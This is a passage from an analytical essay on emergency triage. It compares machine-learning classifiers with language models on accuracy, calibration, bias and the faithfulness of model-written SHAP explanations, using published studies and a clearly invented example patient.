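| Düsseldorf (230 with appendicitis, 71 without) | ClaMPAPP | 93.5% | 39.4% | 15 | 43 |
| Düsseldorf | GPT-5.5 | 66.1% | 85.9% | 78 | 10 |

In Regensburg, ClaMPAPP made fewer errors of both kinds, so it is the better choice however the two are weighted. In Düsseldorf, it missed far fewer cases but raised over four times as many false alarms. Bateni and Abdolali describe this as the better trade-off for triage, and ClaMPAPP was also more accurate there, at 80.7% against 70.8%. But 76% of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis, and in such a group a system that flags nearly every child will look accurate.

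Youden's index, which does not depend on how common the disease is, gives the opposite ranking. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or the share of sick patients flagged minus the share of well patients flagged. A system that flags at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In Düsseldorf, ClaMPAPP scored 0.33 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.52. Two other commercial models, OpenAI's o3-pro (0.48) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (0.49), also scored higher than ClaMPAPP.

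Youden's index has its own weakness, since it takes no account of how bad each error is. The better test is to include the costs. If π is the share of patients with appendicitis, ClaMPAPP does less harm than GPT-5.5 when

C_FN / C_FP > (1 − π)/π × (0.606 − 0.141) / (0.935 − 0.661)

The last fraction, the difference in false-alarm rates divided by the difference in sensitivities, is about 1.7. Among the Düsseldorf children, ClaMPAPP is the better choice as long as a miss is at least about half as bad as a false alarm, and everyone would accept that it is. Suppose instead that only 100 of 1,000 patients have appendicitis.

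| Per 1,000 patients, 100 with appendicitis | Missed cases | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts as 9 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 6.5 | 545 | 604 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.9 | 127 | 432 |

ClaMPAPP has about 27 fewer misses than GPT-5.5 but 418 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Some hospitals will think it is, since a burst appendix can kill a child, but a hospital that considers a miss only nine times as bad should prefer GPT-5.5. The calculation assumes that each system's sensitivity and specificity would stay the same in a less sick group of patients, and they might not.

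Both systems' operating points can be changed from those in the table. ClaMPAPP gives a continuous score, so a hospital could raise its threshold to reduce false alarms. Its AUC in Düsseldorf was 0.804. If the scores of children with and without appendicitis follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with that AUC would catch about 55% of cases at GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate, whereas GPT-5.5 caught 66%. This assumption is reasonable because it predicts ClaMPAPP's actual sensitivity almost exactly. The gap could still be due to chance, since only 71 children did not have appendicitis, but a new threshold might not be enough for ClaMPAPP to match GPT-5.5. Yamin and colleagues shifted the decisions of several language models by stating how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

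### Doubts about the appendicitis test

ClaMPAPP's Düsseldorf counts are the same as those Bateni and Abdolali report elsewhere for LightGBM, a tree method they decided not to use. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error. For XGBoost on its own, they report 19 missed cases and 38 false alarms. With these counts, the break-even ratio at 10% prevalence falls only from about 15 to about 14.

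Software, not clinicians, produced the notes. It put each child's data into a fixed template, and Llama-3.1-8B reworded the result as if the patient were speaking. The same model then extracted the data for the classifier, which may have been easier because it had worded the notes itself. In a hand check of 31 notes, the rewording had lost or altered about 3.4% of the details. Real notes are harder to read because they contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and text copied from earlier visits.

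The classifier's inputs include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows at triage. Children who need surgery are likely to stay longer than those sent home with a stomach ache, so this input may partly reveal the outcome the classifier is meant to predict. The notes given to the language models may have included it too, but only the classifier had learned from past patients what it implied. Blood tests and ultrasound findings are also inputs, so ClaMPAPP could at best support a decision made well after triage.

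Its probabilities were also poorly calibrated. In Regensburg the AUC was 0.982, but the calibration intercept was −2.9, which means a reported risk of 50% corresponded to an actual rate of about 5%. In Düsseldorf the slope was 0.51, so the predictions were too extreme. Recalibration corrected both, though Bateni and Abdolali fitted and tested the correction on the same children. They recommend reading the output as a relative score until someone has validated it locally. If a language model accurately reported the raw figure to a doctor as the child's risk, the doctor would still get a badly wrong number.

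The best evidence for the classifier concerns consistency. Bateni and Abdolali swapped the two halves of each note, had Llama reword it again, and repeated the test. In Regensburg, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.4%, while ClaMPAPP's fell from 85.1% to 80.7%. In Düsseldorf, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.7% and passed ClaMPAPP's, which fell to 76.4%. A hospital could not confidently set a threshold for a language model whose accuracy rises or falls by around ten percentage points when the facts are supposed to be the same.

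### General-purpose language models on real patients

The largest test on real triage patients covered 39,375 people at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, asked for an ESI level, and compared it with the level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned.

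The paper's main measure was weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It penalizes a disagreement of two levels four times as heavily as a disagreement of one. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest, at 0.467, and GPT-5 in its fast "Instant" mode scored lowest, at 0.176. (For Claude Sonnet 4, the paper gives about 0.467 in its abstract and 0.402 in its results.) The models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians did. They had particular trouble deciding whom to send to the shock room, where the sickest patients go.

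These scores are poor, but they measure agreement with physicians, not patient outcomes. A model that spotted emergencies the physicians had missed would score lower for it. Nedos and colleagues used one fixed prompt for every model, with no examples from the hospital and no stated weighting of under-triage against over-triage. They also did not test a classifier on the same patients.

The models made very different kinds of error when asked whether each patient needed admission. Claude Sonnet 4 had a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 76%. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. DeepSeek, which agreed best with the physicians on triage level, gave unusable answers for 9.6% of patients, often enough to matter in a busy department. The results show that a hospital should not assume that two well-known language models will behave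 alike. But stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 models, have since replaced all the models in this study, so the results are little evidence of how accurate today's best models would be.

### Language models trained or corrected on outcomes

A language model that gave a calibrated risk along with its reasons would remove much of the need for a separate classifier. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) set out to build one in *TRIAGE*, and first examined why ordinary language models are bad at estimating risk. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whether each of 3,228 patients would die in hospital, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the patient's risk.

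When the language model answered immediately, its confidence varied from patient to patient. When it reasoned first, its confidence was at least 99.98% for every patient, which made it useless for ranking them. In 71.7% of cases, the written reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, that nearly determined the answer. The reasoning also tended to give evidence for only one outcome.

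Jang and colleagues changed the form of the reasoning. Their model sets out the evidence for survival and the evidence for death separately, then answers without any summing-up. If its raw scores for "yes" and "no" at that point are a and b, the risk is

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A small model, with four billion parameters, was trained in two stages. It first learned from two-sided reasoning written by a larger model, with each example ending in the patient's true outcome. It then generated its own reasoning and was rewarded for scoring patients who had the outcome well above those who did not.

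Across four datasets on death in hospital and one on sepsis, the trained model had an average AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.870 for the best specialized neural network, which gives no reasons. The trained model's expected calibration error averaged 0.038, compared with 0.219 for the strongest earlier method using a language model. Clinicians rated its two-sided reasons 0.62 points more helpful than one-sided ones, but no more correct. Erasing the measurements that the reasons cited changed the predictions far more than erasing the same number at random, which is some evidence that the reasons reflect what the model used.

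The patients were seriously ill and had repeated measurements over time, so the result may not hold for triage, where a nurse takes a single set of vital signs. The calibration comparison also left out the specialized networks. Even so, the study weakens the second premise, because a small language model matched purpose-built predictors at ranking patients. Training was essential, since GPT-5.1, which was not trained on these patients, had an AUC of 0.722 on sepsis, against 0.893 for the small trained model.

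A hospital can also correct a general language model's probabilities without retraining it. Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, did this for lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer. A language model reads a description of the nodule and states how confident it is that the nodule is malignant, and Platt scaling turns this into a probability. Cases between 22% and 78% go to a classifier trained on the images. This reverses the ML-first order, since the language model decides first and the classifier takes the doubtful cases.

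The language model settled 76.5% of the 955 nodules. The combined system was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the image classifier alone, though the classifier's AUC was slightly higher. However, the description of each nodule came from radiologists' ratings of its shape and edges, and the correct answers came from their ratings of malignancy. Islam and colleagues also left out the nodules that radiologists found ambiguous, where help would matter most.

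In their study, the language models' performance also depended on how the ratings were written. With numbers instead of a sentence, the AUC of Mistral-Large fell from 0.901 to 0.564, and that of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from 0.907 to 0.804. The models may have been unable to interpret a score of 4 for "margin", whereas a classifier trained on the table would have learned its meaning from the data.

### Decision models

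In autumn 2026 researchers began testing a newer kind of system, the decision model, on medical tasks. It reads a description of a case and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), such a model scores the options at each step of a patient's care, and fixed rules then carry out the decision. A decision model could replace XGBoost in an ML-first workflow and, unlike XGBoost, could read notes directly, but it would still need a separate explanation layer.

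*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for triage. It compared Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, with four general-purpose language models. At 135 points in 62 cases, each model had to choose between urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care and asking for more information. Jev's probabilities had the lowest (best) Brier score of the five, 0.610, where giving all four answers equal probability scores 0.75, but Jev ranked only fourth at choosing the right action. Its expected calibration error was 0.226, which is far too high for a hospital to read its output as a risk.

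Jev identified 22 of the 26 urgent cases but only 3 of the 37 that needed more information. The best of the others, GPT Sol, identified 10 of those 37. When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it identified 36 of the 37, but it also wrongly flagged over half of the cases that had enough. If a patient says only that they feel dizzy, a triage nurse can ask a follow-up question, which may be more useful than a probability. A classifier such as XGBoost has the same weakness as Jev, because it returns a risk no matter how many of its inputs are missing.

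You and colleagues also checked how consistently Jev judged whether it had enough information. Rewording the question changed 15 to 17 of its 135 answers, depending on the format, while repeating the identical request changed one or two. A fixed set of decision trees always gives the same output for the same inputs.

Other medical tests suggest that calibration varies between decision models. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev was right on 98.3% of the answers it rated at least 90% likely, which almost exactly matched its stated probabilities. Another model, Solar Decide, gave such answers an average probability of 97.9% but was right on only 89.2%. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports no practical advantage in calibration over GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model. On a wider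 set of tasks in *SO-Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and the related GPT-6 Luna outperformed every decision model tested, though they were far slower. Good calibration on exam questions does not guarantee good calibration in predicting whether patients will deteriorate, because an exam question has one right answer, while a patient with a 10% risk may or may not deteriorate.

### What the comparison depends on

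The second premise is only partly supported. The evidence from emergency departments is stronger for classifiers, and the tests on swapped and reworded text favour a system that works from a fixed table. But the evidence that classifiers predict better is weak. ClaMPAPP won clearly only at the hospital where it was trained. At the second hospital, whether it or GPT-5.5 is better depends on the cost ratio, and *TRIAGE* shows that a language model trained on patients' outcomes can match specialized predictors.

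Training on outcomes may therefore matter more than the type of model. The model that sets the priority should give a probability whose accuracy the hospital has checked on its own patients, and the model should change only when the hospital decides to change it. For ordinary triage data, gradient-boosted trees can meet these conditions and are cheap and well understood. A language model that a hospital trains and runs itself could also meet them, but a general-purpose model that only names a triage level does not.

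Bateni and Abdolali tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models such as GPT-6 may change the comparison. A more convincing test would use the same real triage notes for a classifier and a current language model, at a hospital new to both. It would set each one's threshold from the same cost ratio and judge them by what later happened to the patients.

### Bias inherited from past triage

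The system with better average accuracy could still be the worse choice if its errors fell mainly on certain patients. A classifier can reproduce a pattern such as the under-triage of Black patients at Kaiser Permanente, even if race is not one of its inputs.

A model picks up nurses' bias most directly if it trains on the triage levels they assigned in the past. It would also learn to copy the downgrades they made for lack of beds. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization* notes that AI-based triage has been shown to limit human bias, but a model can hardly do that if it learns to copy biased decisions.

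A classifier can also use past triage decisions as an input. The model in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) makes predictions three hours after a patient arrives, using the nurse's ESI level among other data. The classifier learns the average risk of patients at each level. If nurses often assign level 3 to Black patients who should be at level 2, it will tend to underestimate these patients' risk unless their other data correct the error. The model does not use race as an input, but the paper compares results between racial groups, which is the way to detect this kind of problem.

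Training on later outcomes instead of nurses' triage levels avoids copying those levels directly, and the tool that Taylor and colleagues evaluated does this. But some of its outcomes are also decisions by clinicians. For example, 12% of patients in each of two groups might become critically ill, but doctors might send all of them to intensive care in the first group and only four-fifths in the second. A classifier that perfectly predicts each group's rate of admission to intensive care will give the groups risks of 12% and 9.6%. With a threshold of 10%, nurses will escalate the first group and leave the second to wait. The reliability diagram will look perfect for both groups because it uses the same distorted outcome.

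Language models learn from text far beyond any one hospital, so they bring biases from elsewhere. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center looked for these biases using records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, asked AI models which to see first, and then changed a single detail. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the study included 221,556 tests and that a stigmatizing label in the record pushed some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

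A classifier can have this problem too, because a list of current medical problems may contain the same kind of label. But a hospital can see every input to a classifier and remove one that does harm, whereas a language model reading a full note may pick up on any word in it. The hospital can run the UT Southwestern test on either system, using its own records, by changing one detail and seeing whether the priority changes. It also needs to record its patients' demographics. The hospital in Thessaloniki keeps no data on ethnicity, so Nedos and colleagues could not check whether any of their seven models treated ethnic groups differently.

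## How a language model is made to explain a classifier

A hospital that lets a classifier set the priority still needs a readable explanation of a prediction made by several hundred decision trees. Because the language model has no access to the trees, other software first calculates how much each input moved the prediction, and the language model then puts those numbers into prose. Whether it can report the classifier's reasons faithfully, as the third premise requires, depends on which numbers it receives and what it adds to them.

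### From prediction to text

A typical system works in six steps. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes most of them in detail for a tool that detects abnormal heart rhythms.

1. Prediction: the classifier turns the patient's data into a risk, and ordinary code compares that risk with the decision threshold.
2. Feature attribution: a second program calculates how much each input raised or lowered this one prediction. The most widely used method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.
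3. Prompt: code copies the results into a fixed template. The heart-rhythm template includes the prediction, the classifier's confidence, a starting value and the inputs with the largest attributions, each with its measured value and direction.
4. Text: the language model writes the explanation. In the heart-rhythm tool it must state the decision, rank the reasons, interpret them briefly and end with a caution, using only the evidence in the prompt.
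5. Checks: a person or a program compares the text with the numbers.
6. Display: the clinician sees the text, usually next to the risk.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed different amounts. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The attribution for input i is

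φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, calculates how much the output changes when input i is added, and averages that change over every possible order. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and M is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the classifier's average output when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the others vary as they do among other patients. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in output from adding input i to S.

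Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, oxygen saturation and heart rate, and gives these outputs for one patient:

| Inputs with the patient's own values | Average output in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3.476 |
| Oxygen saturation only | −2.876 |
| Heart rate only | −3.176 |
| Both | −2.176 |

Oxygen saturation adds 0.6 if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.8. Heart rate adds 0.3 or 0.7, so it gets 0.5. Together they add 1.3, which is exactly the gap between the first row and the last. The attributions always add up in this way, because in any order the steps lead from the average output to the patient's own. For every patient,

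F(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where F(x) is the classifier's output in log-odds and φ₀, the base value, is its average output. With 20 inputs there are over a million sets to consider, but for decision trees a shortcut called TreeSHAP gives the exact answer quickly.

Some systems use a simpler calculation that lacks this property. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, Wang, Jian and Wu (2026) predict which patients will have poor pain control after abdominal surgery. They shuffle one input at a time among the patients and record how much the prediction changes, which they call a "SHAP-inspired" method. In the two-input example, shuffling oxygen saturation would lower the output by 1.0 on average, and shuffling heart rate would lower it by 0.7. These add up to 1.7, but the two inputs together raised the output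 by only 1.3. Such numbers can show which inputs matter most, but a text can't present them as parts that add up to the patient's risk.

### An invented patient

Suppose a triage classifier estimates the risk of critical illness, and the average risk is 3%, or −3.476 in log-odds. (The base value is strictly the average of all patients' log-odds, which may correspond to a slightly different risk.) A 71-year-old arrives with an oxygen saturation of 91%, a heart rate of 118 and asthma on record. The effects of the classifier's other inputs cancel out.

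| Input | Contribution in log-odds | Running total | Equivalent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −3.476 | 3.0% |
| Low oxygen saturation | +0.80 | −2.676 | 6.4% |
| Fast heart rate | +0.50 | −2.176 | 10.2% |
| Age | +0.30 | −1.876 | 13.3% |
| Recorded asthma | −0.50 | −2.376 | 8.5% |

The hospital's threshold is 10%, so at 8.5% the patient stays at the lower priority. Without the asthma term the risk would be 13.3%, and the system would recommend a higher priority. The negative number means that recorded asthma lowers this classifier's estimate for this patient because of some pattern in the training data, not that asthma protects anyone.

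The contributions add up in log-odds but not in percentage points. In the table, the fast heart rate raises the risk from 6.4% to 10.2%, but if it were added first, it would raise the risk only from 3.0% to 4.9%. If an explanation credits the heart rate with 3.8 percentage points, that figure depends on the order in which the contributions were added. The 13.3% also needs careful wording because it is the total without asthma's contribution, which may differ from the risk the classifier would give if the record said "no asthma". To find that risk, the hospital would have to change the entry and run the classifier again.

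Code could turn these numbers into the following prompt:

> Explain this prediction to a triage nurse in under 100 words.
>
> Predicted risk of critical illness: 8.5%. Threshold: 10%. Recommendation: keep the lower priority.
>
> Average risk: 3.0%.
>
> Contributions in log-odds: oxygen saturation 91%, +0.80; heart rate 118, +0.50; recorded asthma, −0.50; age 71, +0.30; all other inputs together, 0.00.
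>
> Predicted risk without the asthma contribution: 13.3%, above the threshold.
>
> Use only these figures. Say whether each contribution raises or lowers the risk. Do not give medical reasons for a contribution or suggest a diagnosis or treatment.

A faithful explanation would be:

> The estimated risk of critical illness is 8.5%, below the 10% threshold, so the recommendation is to keep the lower priority. The average risk is 3%. Low oxygen saturation (91%) raised the estimate most, followed by a fast heart rate (118) and age (71). Recorded asthma lowered the estimate as much as the heart rate raised it, measured in log-odds. Without the asthma contribution, the estimate would be 13.3%, above the threshold.

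The last two sentences are the most useful because they show the nurse that the recommendation depends on a single entry in the record. The nurse may already have doubts, since both vital signs are outside the ESI's limits.

This explanation is possible only because the prompt includes every contribution that matters. Many systems pass on just the largest few. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), which studies explanations of decisions about credit, jobs and education, uses the top three. For the invented patient, a limit of three would drop age, and the remaining contributions would add up to a risk of 6.4% instead of 8.5%. A limit of two could drop asthma, which ties with heart rate for second place. The language model would then have to explain a low priority using only two inputs that point to a high one. A line for "all other inputs together"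 at least shows that some contributions are missing.

### Checking the text against the numbers

Even with a complete prompt, a language model can copy a number wrongly or reverse a direction. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) presents an automatic check for such errors. One language model writes a text about the four most important inputs, and another extracts each input's rank, direction and value from that text. Simple code compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction.

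In one of their examples, the text explaining a prediction about a school student gave the student's score for going out with friends as 5 instead of 4, described weekend drinking as raising the prediction when it had lowered it, and swapped the order of two inputs. In their best set-up, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of correction cut the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

A hospital could adopt this check cheaply, but it covers only rank, direction and value. If the text about the invented patient said that asthma lowered the risk "because asthma attacks usually respond quickly to treatment", it would pass, since the direction is right and the check does not test the reason given. He and Martens also assume that the SHAP values describe the classifier correctly, and the check tests only whether the text matches those values.

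### What four clinical systems pass on

Medical systems differ widely in what they give the language model and what they allow it to write. Two examples are Wang and colleagues' pain model and Yu and colleagues' cost-aware heart-failure system. A third, *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), comes from Alabama and used 42,464 emergency visits by patients with mental health conditions to predict who would return within 30 days. A fourth, *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is a Taiwanese study that used intensive-care records from Boston to test whether a classifier's output improves a language model's advice.

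| System | What the language model receives | Limits on what it may write | How people or software judged the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Patient's data, SHAP values, risk thresholds, averages for all patients | It may rephrase and compare, but not add clinical insights | Two students compared 100 texts with the records and SHAP values |
| Yeh and colleagues | Patient's data, with or without the predicted risk and SHAP values | Strict format in two of three prompts, but the task includes recommending tests and treatment | Another language model scored the advice out of 100 |
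| Wang and colleagues | Patient's data, predicted risk, approximate attributions | No new diagnoses, treatment advice or causal claims | The researchers checked texts by hand but published no error counts |
| Yu and colleagues | Patient's data, predicted risk, threshold, error counts at nearby thresholds, costs | No vague advice; one prompt also forbids speculation about later treatment | Three clinicians reviewed texts for 10 invented patients |

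The heart-failure system gives the language model no attributions, although Yu and colleagues had calculated SHAP values for their classifier. In their example, the classifier placed an 86-year-old man with an oxygen saturation of 85% below the threshold. The language model wrote that he looked frail and that his low score was "possibly due to preserved albumin and hemodynamic stability". Because the prompt contained no attributions, nothing in it could confirm or refute this guess.

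The system then passed that answer to the next prompt. The second text omitted the word "possibly" and listed "preserved albumin, stable vital signs, and no malignancy or dialysis" as facts that moderated the man's risk. An oxygen saturation of 85% is hardly stable, and his data don't mention dialysis. They contain the abbreviation HD, which the prompt defines as a prescription for loop diuretics, but the language model probably took it to mean hemodialysis. The prompt also gives the man's risk as 10%, but the paper's list of patients gives it as 1%. If the prompt is wrong, comparing the text with the prompt won't reveal the error.

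### Better predictions and better explanations

In the Alabama study, the XGBoost classifier's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.76 when the researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to sort complaints, substance use, housing and similar details from the free-text notes into categories the classifier could use. The language model's explanations did not contribute to the gain because they came after the prediction.

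The evidence about the explanations themselves is a check of their accuracy. A medical student and a graduate student in informatics each found 99 of 100 texts free of errors, and the only mistake was a 92 that should have been 93. Both gave a score of 99 on all four criteria, including logical coherence. A wrong digit should not lower the score for coherence, so they probably made one overall judgment and entered it for all four criteria. The result is still encouraging, but finding no serious error in 100 texts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 250 texts a year at a hospital with this many visits.

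Ahmed and colleagues conclude that their method "substantially enhanced interpretability", but they did not measure interpretability. The students checked whether the texts were correct, and nobody tested whether clinicians understood the prediction better with the text than with a SHAP chart. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the effect on clinicians' trust or decisions. Wang and colleagues describe their texts as coherent and consistent with the attributions, but they give no figures for either quality and did not test the texts with clinicians.

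Yeh and colleagues measured a difference in the quality of advice. They gave GPT-4o the data of 120 intensive-care patients in three versions: the data alone, with the predicted risk of death, and with both the risk and the SHAP values. They repeated this with three prompts.

| Prompt | Patient's data only | With risk | With risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
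| Detailed instructions | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Detailed, over five turns | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

The classifier's output added 1.2 to 5.3 points out of 100. Replacing the simple prompt with the five-turn one added 20 points, even without the classifier's output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the scoring. Its scores agreed closely with those of six clinicians on an earlier set of 90 answers, but those answers came from all three prompts and differed a lot in quality, so the agreement doesn't show that the model can reliably detect a one-point difference. The study reports no test of whether the texts described the SHAP values correctly. GPT-4o took 35 seconds on average to write a five-turn report, though a triage explanation would be far shorter.

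Clinicians' opinions provide further evidence. In the heart-failure study, a clinician who had helped to develop the system rated the accuracy of its texts from 1 to 5. Texts on the prediction's certainty scored 4.2, and texts on how to reduce future risks scored 1.7. Two outside clinicians felt that the explanations captured the key factors in the decision, but they can't have been judging faithfulness, because neither they nor the language model had the attributions. Of the 12 cardiologists who saw the heart-rhythm explanations, 11 reported more trust in the system. Trust is useful only if clinicians withhold it when the classifier is wrong. Testing this requires a trial in which clinicians make decisions, such as the trial of GutGPT, a chat tool for assessing bleeding risk.

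### Restating attributions and adding medical knowledge

Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish descriptions, which restate attributions in sentences, from narratives, which connect them through cause and effect. For example, "Recorded asthma lowered the estimate" is a description, while "Asthma lowered the estimate because staff treat asthma patients quickly" is part of a narrative. Anyone with the SHAP table can check the description, because it concerns the classifier. The narrative adds a claim about hospitals that might be true, but SHAP values can't show why the training data contained the pattern, and the language model has had no access to the data or the hospital.

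Comparisons with other patients fall between the two. A text from the Alabama system might compare a patient's four visits in two months with an average of 1.03. The comparison adds to the attribution, but a program can verify it because the average comes from the hospital's own data.

There are good reasons to want more than a bare description. *NEURON* (2026) describes a system that combines SHAP values with retrieved medical knowledge. Its texts scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, against 0.56 for the SHAP values alone. The texts mentioned inputs that accounted for 94% of the total attribution. That figure measures coverage, so a text could score well even if it got the direction of an input's effect wrong or invented a cause.

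A plain restatement is sometimes misleading. In Alabama, the entry for exercise was "unclear" in 60% of visits, and this entry influenced predictions. A text saying that unclear exercise habits raised a patient's risk could be faithful to the classifier. But "unclear" mostly means that nobody wrote anything down, and Ahmed and colleagues advise clinicians to read it as a sign of an incomplete assessment. A nurse would need to know this to make sense of the explanation.

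Added knowledge can look like part of the attribution. Wang and colleagues forbade causal claims, yet their published interpretation of one 72-year-old patient, whose body mass index (BMI) was 18.6, cites "vulnerability (age, low BMI)". In their general analysis, risk rose when BMI was above about 27. The classifier may have treated this patient differently because of his other data, but the table of cases gives no attribution figures, so a reader can't tell whether his low BMI raised his predicted risk or is only a plausible explanation for it.

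A language model can also get a higher quality score for such additions. When Yeh and colleagues compared language models, GPT-5 mini scored 96.0 and GPT-4o mini 83.5. In the example they publish, both named the same main risk factors, but GPT-5 mini gave more detail by adding possible causes and disease mechanisms. A doctor planning treatment may want these, but a nurse trying to judge whether the classifier's recommendation is sound would be reading the language model's own opinion presented as an explanation of the classifier's.

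A hospital can supply medical context itself so that the language model doesn't have to invent it. Clinicians could write one short note for each input in advance, for example that "unclear" usually means "not recorded", or that a negative asthma term is no reason to discount a low oxygen reading. Code would add the relevant notes below the generated text under a separate heading. A classifier with 20 inputs would need only about 20 notes, and the hospital could review them all before using the system on patients.

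## Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A sentence in a generated explanation can be true or false of the patient and, separately, of the classifier. A nurse may find it convincing whether or not it is true of either. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's inner workings, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to the user.

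The invented 71-year-old, whose recorded asthma pulled the estimated risk just below the threshold, shows how far these can come apart. Every combination is possible:

| Sentence in the explanation | True of the patient? | True of the classifier? | Convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen is a warning sign, and it raised the estimate most. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asthma does not protect this patient, but it lowered the estimate. | Yes | Yes | No |
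| Asthma adds to the danger of low oxygen, and it raised the estimate. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A heart rate of 118 is a warning sign, but it lowered the estimate. | Yes | No | No |
| Low oxygen is less worrying in someone with known asthma, and the asthma lowered the estimate. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asthma prevents critical illness, and it lowered the estimate. | No | Yes | No |
| The heart rate is normal, and it lowered the estimate. | No | No | Yes |
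| An oxygen saturation of 91% is healthy, and it lowered the estimate. | No | No | No |

The last column is a guess about what would convince a busy nurse, and the sentence about a normal heart rate would convince only someone who had not looked at the monitor. The claim that asthma raised the estimate is the hardest error to catch, because a nurse can check it only against medical knowledge, and it is medically plausible. It also hides the one fact about the classifier that might have led the nurse to overrule the classifier's estimate.

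Language models can easily write explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost to predict death in intensive care. They then had a small language model explain each prediction from the patient's data and the predicted risk, without any attributions. The explanations scored 0.67 on an automatic measure of clinical plausibility, but their overlap with the classifier's three largest SHAP attributions was only 0.17 (1 would mean identical lists), and half named none of the three. When the language model worked through clinical guidelines first, its score for using guidelines rose from 0.14 to 0.76, but the overlap fell to 0.08. With only 14 cases, the fall could be chance, but these results give no sign that better medical reasoning brings an explanation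 closer to the classifier.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The asthma example has a real precedent. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project that trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. These included a neural network and a set of simple rules that was less accurate but easy to read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying.

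Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a member of the project recalls asking its doctors about the rule. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. They also said that people with asthma may pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner.

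A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit could have withdrawn the treatment that made these patients look safe. Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but in a form nobody could read. Even if the team had removed the asthma problem, the network might have contained other bad patterns that the rules had missed. A later model, built so that people could read the effect of each input, also predicted lower risk for patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls this model good for a health insurer but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under usual care, whereas a triage nurse decides what care they get.

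Suppose a language model had written explanations for the neural network. It could have hidden the pattern by leaving asthma out, or by writing that asthma raised the risk, as most readers would expect. It could also have justified the pattern by writing that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get prompt care, so fewer of them die. That is close to the doctors' explanation, and it may well be true of the patients in the data. But it would reassure a nurse about a pattern that should be a warning. If the nurse relied on the low score to decide how long someone with asthma could wait, that person would lose the prompt care. The bare sentence "A history of asthma lowered the estimate" sounds wrong, so readers are more likely to ask why.

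Finding such a pattern should not depend on whether a nurse has time to look for it. The project found its asthma rule by reading the model before anyone used it on patients. A hospital can do something similar with a classifier made of many trees. Before launch, clinicians can review how each input changes the predictions across thousands of past patients.

### When the attributions mislead

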